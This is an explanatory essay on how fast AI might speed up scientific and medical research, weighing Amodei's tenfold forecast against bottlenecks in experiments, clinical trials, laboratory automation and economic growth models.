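This evidence has other explanations. A scientist who makes one major discovery gets more money, equipment and students, which makes a second more likely. Biologists also spent part of CRISPR's 25 years gathering data. They worked out what the bacterial sequences were for only after sequencing enough viruses to find matching DNA.

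The tenfold figure also depends on the rest of biology speeding up as much as major discoveries do. If major discoveries supplied half of all progress and came ten times as often, while the other half stayed at the old rate, progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Amodei reaches the tenfold figure by assuming that nearly everything else in biology follows from the major discoveries.

Amodei doesn't predict a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments and new equipment take time, and researchers have to go through a certain number of rounds to learn what they can't deduce. He is therefore very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since many projects could run side by side.

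Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, puts even more weight on thinking. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Beam, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". Beam says most Nobel Prizes in biology went to people who connected separate areas of the field, whereas brute force produces only a slightly better drug. But experiments must confirm a connection before it wins a prize, and Beam's point doesn't cover how long that takes. Lila itself runs automated laboratories. It says its approach produced an experimental cell therapy for cancer at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort. That figure comes from the company's own case study and measures cost, not time. Lila and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the value of machine intelligence.

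### Ways around a slow experiment

A more capable researcher might need fewer experiments. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, says that 90% of attempts in the field fail. Ringeisen thinks researchers could either automate the work and make many more attempts, or build a better model of the disease so that fewer fail. Raising the success rate from 10% to 30% would cut the average number of attempts per success from ten to just over three.

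Parallel work can also save time, up to a point. Suppose a project needs 40 two-week experiments in eight rounds of five, and each round depends on the results of the previous one. One test rig would take 80 weeks. Five rigs would take 16 weeks, and adding more would not shorten that. If an AI learned enough from each round to need only four rounds, the project would take eight weeks.

Extra rigs can still help if the laboratory starts later rounds before it knows which experiments it will need. Suppose each result points to one of ten possible follow-ups. The laboratory could run the first experiment and all ten follow-ups together on 11 rigs, completing two rounds in the time of one. Running three rounds at once would take 111 rigs and four would take 1,111, so a thousandfold increase in equipment would make the sequence only four times faster. If AI could narrow the ten follow-ups to two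 each time, running four rounds at once would take only 15 rigs. Extra rigs and better predictions would therefore speed up the work much more together than either would alone.

Mass production could make the robots cheap. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might design its own robots and equipment. If robots also did most of the work of building more robots, their number could grow exponentially. If it doubled every year, it would be about 1,000 times as large after ten years. Nobody knows how quickly it could double, because that depends on mines, power stations and component factories as well as assembly.

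The factories would also need time to improve. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, calls such aids "parallelization technology" and argues that progress depends on both the number of researchers and how fast these aids improve.

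Simulation can replace some physical tests, most easily where scientists know the equations and can solve them. Nobody has such equations for a patient, so a drug company could trust a simulated trial only after the simulator had correctly predicted many real ones. Chaotic systems are harder still. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold every five days, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only five days, and a faster computer without better measurements extends it by almost nothing.

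### Better drugs and smaller trials

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. A rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

where d is the average benefit of the drug and s is the usual spread between patients. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If d is a fifth of s, each group needs about 400 patients. If the drug works three times as well, each group needs only about 44.

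For rentosertib, a ninth of the planned 320 patients would be about 36. At the planned rate, Insilico could enrol them in three months instead of 26. Treating the last patient would still take a year unless the stronger effect also showed up sooner. Such a small trial would also provide little evidence about safety. Even if all 36 patients took the drug and none had a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect could be as high as 8%.

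Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared after nine months, as an example of speed. The vaccines worked very well, but their trials still needed tens of thousands of volunteers because only a small share would catch the virus during the trial. Amodei thinks that taking about a year per drug would be fast enough for the forecast if companies test many drugs at once and each needs only a few tries. A treatment for ageing would be harder to test because its effects might take decades to appear, so researchers would need an early marker that reliably predicts them.

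### The execution gap

Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, has worked on both the software and the hardware of automated chemistry, and collaborated on a robotic system that made drug molecules by reactions AI had planned, though only within narrow limits. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, argues that chemists already have plenty of ideas and that the slow part is making and testing them, a problem he calls the "execution gap". Some molecules take months or years to make, and those that AI ranks highest often disappoint when chemists test them.

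Part of the gap is missing detail in AI-written recipes, which Coley compares to the classroom exercise in which children write instructions for a robot to make a sandwich and discover how much they left out. Laboratory materials are also hard to handle, because powders stick, liquids turn out too thick for the equipment, and some intermediate products are unstable. The best automated laboratories work quickly, but only on questions their equipment can test, so a more capable AI wouldn't help much if the robots can't make the most promising molecule.

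Amodei thinks powerful AI would get around some of the bottlenecks by telling people which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students, and by inventing new laboratory methods. People can handle materials that today's robots can't, but their speed would then limit the work. Coley thinks that with better planning, sensors, dexterity and fault recovery, ordering a physical experiment might one day feel much like starting a long simulation. The two disagree most about how soon that could happen and how much of the work better AI could do by itself.

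### Duraisamy's estimates by field

Duraisamy sorts the obstacles to progress into five kinds: deep insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and money, and verification and regulation. AI mainly helps with insight and routine labour, along with parts of data collection and verification. The mix of obstacles varies by field, so the estimated limits on the speedup range from 10 times for pure mathematics to 1.4 times for commercial aviation.

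Mathematicians can test an idea with little effort, and a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. In aviation, much of the work comes after engineers show that a design flies. The manufacturer still needs a supply chain and a new production line, and airlines have to retrain pilots and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The limit of 1.4 therefore applies to changing the whole industry, and AI might speed up the work leading to a prototype's first flight by more than that. Duraisamy gives no figure for drugs or materials.

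Both sides cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Amodei treats it as proof that AI can solve a problem that decades of careful physical modelling had not. Duraisamy guesses that the training data took 100,000 person-years of doctoral work to produce. Both points are fair, because AlphaFold made each prediction much faster, but only after biologists had measured a great many structures. In a field without such measurements, researchers would have to make them first.

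Duraisamy also asks how anyone would train an AI to do good science when the goal is unclear. Chess has a winner, but a drug developer has to weigh benefit against side effects, cost and access. In turbulence, Duraisamy's subject, researchers don't always agree on what counts as progress. Duraisamy still accepts that AI might invent tools that ease the physical bottlenecks.

### People and organisations

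In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Electricity is a useful precedent because factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, as they first had to rebuild their factories around them.

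Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. This is not quite fair to Amodei, who includes trial rules, public habits and government behaviour among the limits. The two sides disagree about how quickly AI could help change those limits. Amodei expects AI to find more ways around them over time, for example by improving the trial system or reducing the need for human trials.

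Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who only point out that clinical trials take years. They want researchers to ask which parts of a trial could go faster, what prevents more testing by computer, and how regulators could work differently. Some of the answers, such as adding hospitals to speed up recruitment, don't require better AI.

They also see a growing gap between how well AI reasons on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it reasons on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If the gap persists, AI's results in mathematics are a poor guide to how well it will choose a research question in biology.

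### Weak links and a simple production function

Economists make a general version of the bottleneck argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe an economy in which every task is essential, so the scarcest ones, which they call "weak links", limit total output however plentiful the others become. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes these constraints.

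A production function with two inputs shows what is at stake:

output = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/E)

C is the amount of thinking and E is the amount of experimental work, and both start at 1. If E stays at 1, raising C to 10 increases output from 1 to 1.82, and raising C to 100 increases it to 1.98. Output stays below 2 however large C gets.

If E doesn't change, this is Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on thinking. The maximum speedup depends on that share, as in Duraisamy's estimates for mathematics and aviation.

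The formula also assumes that thinking is a poor replacement for experiments. A more general version is

output = (0.5Cʳ + 0.5Eʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The simple formula is the case σ = 0.5. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × E. With E still at 1, the results are:

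| How easily thinking replaces experiments | σ | Output at C = 10 | Output at C = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Fairly easily | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| Very easily | 2.58 | 4.61 | 35.4 | None |

Much of the dispute is about which rows apply. If a biologist can usually work out an experiment's result from existing knowledge, the lower rows apply and Amodei's forecast looks reasonable. The upper rows apply if the answer is not in any existing data.

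AI can also raise E. Once C has reached 10, doubling it adds only 5% to output in the simple formula, while doubling E adds 83%. If both reach 10, so does output. Even if C were unlimited, E would have to rise to 5 for output to increase tenfold.

A laboratory can raise E by running more experiments or by learning more from each one. In benchmarks of self-driving laboratories, software cut the number of experiments needed by a median factor of six. A saving of that size would in effect raise E to 6, and output at C = 10 would be 7.5. The gain over a good chemist would probably be smaller.

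The two inputs also affect each other. Gerbrand Ceder of the A-Lab told Scientific American that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question, while those who get quick answers start to ask different ones. Faster experiments may therefore also improve the thinking, an effect the formula doesn't include.

### Evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments

The economist Benjamin Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which the typical field had an r close to −1, as in the simple formula. The study measured how different people's contributions combine, so it is only indirect evidence about how thinking and experiments combine. Jones also gives the example that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not grown at anything like that rate.

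AI research offers a more direct test, since its experiments are training runs on computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from AI companies to estimate how well researchers' work can replace computing power. One version measured the total computing power available for research and estimated σ at 2.58, meaning the two replace each other very easily. The other measured how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models and estimated σ at about zero. Neither estimate is reliable, because the data are thin and the method relies on simplifying assumptions.

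The reason for the difference matters for physical research too. A clever team can make up for a lack of equipment only if small, cheap experiments reveal what large ones would. LEAP 71 can learn a lot from one small printed engine, but SPARC's crucial test needs the whole machine, which has taken most of the project's nine-year schedule to build.

Benjamin Jones also estimates how much of research AI would have to take over to speed up progress tenfold. With r at −1, even infinitely capable AI would have to do about half of the research tasks that people do now. If AI did 60% of them, AI and other research machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80% only about 10 times. Extending AI to more tasks therefore matters more than improving it at the tasks it already does. If people still have to do more than half of today's human tasks in the laboratory or the clinic,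 Amodei's country of geniuses would fall short of a tenfold speed-up.

History provides another reason for caution. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, notes that economies have already added a great many researchers, but economic growth in rich countries has not risen with their number. Amodei could reply that exceptional researchers matter more than headcount, and that powerful AI would supply them.

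### Forecasts for software and for the physical economy

The boldest forecasts concern AI research itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. The forecast draws on an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

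If this forecast is right, C could rise enormously within a year or two, but E depends on how fast people and robots can build and operate equipment. With C at 100 and E still at 1, the simple formula gives an output of 1.98, so physical research would speed up about twofold at first. Any further gain would have to come from more or better experiments.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software research separately from other sectors. In its simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. This happens because better technology in one sector helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Bottlenecks don't prevent it in the model if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Infinite growth is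 a mathematical result, not a literal prediction, and means that growth keeps accelerating until the model no longer applies.

Jones and Tonetti reach much later dates. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but only around 2060. In both cases, growth speeds up as automation produces new ideas that lead to more automation, and it explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Part of the evidence is weak, because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in each year.

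Their historical results also show that if American businesses had kept improving their existing machines after 1950 but automated no new tasks, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Charles Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

In both of the opposing models, automation therefore has to reach new tasks, but the models differ on how soon it will. Neither directly forecasts laboratory capacity. To forecast capacity, one would need to estimate how many robots factories can make, how many kinds of experiment those robots can do, and how long each experiment takes. A robot that can run only one assay would add far less to E than one that can also replace a broken pump.

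### The Genesis Mission's target

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to connect AI models, automated facilities and data from the national laboratories. The Department of Energy wants it to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which means a rise of about 7% a year. The goal covers physical research as well as software. Michael Witherell, who directs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Scientific American that the job is to show that AI can "double the pace of science".

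In the simple formula, thinking alone could never quite double output. Doubling it would also require an 11% increase in E if C rose to 10, or a 50% increase if C rose only to 3. Doubling output is therefore a much more modest goal than Amodei's forecast, and moderate investment in laboratories might achieve it if the AI is good enough.

Measuring success will be harder, because research has no natural unit of output. Counting experiments would reward a laboratory for running many uninformative ones. Coley rejects both the number of experiments and the volume of data as measures, and would judge an automated laboratory by how much faster people learn from it. Counting discoveries requires somebody to check them, as the A-Lab's list of new materials showed. A measure of productivity also has to include cost, since a programme that doubled both its results and its budget would be no more productive.

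One workable measure is the time and money needed to reach a result that an outside group has confirmed. The Department of Energy could choose several kinds of project in advance, such as making a predicted material or commissioning an accelerator, and record how long each takes now. It could then give the new tools to randomly chosen laboratories a year or two before the others and compare the two groups. Erwin Gianchandani of the National Science Foundation is working on common standards for equipment and data in automated laboratories, which would make such records easier to compare.

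Even this would miss the benefits that take longest to appear. A drug project that started at the same time as the Genesis Mission and took as long as rentosertib would still be unfinished at the end of the decade, so evaluators would have to use earlier milestones, such as the end of Phase II.
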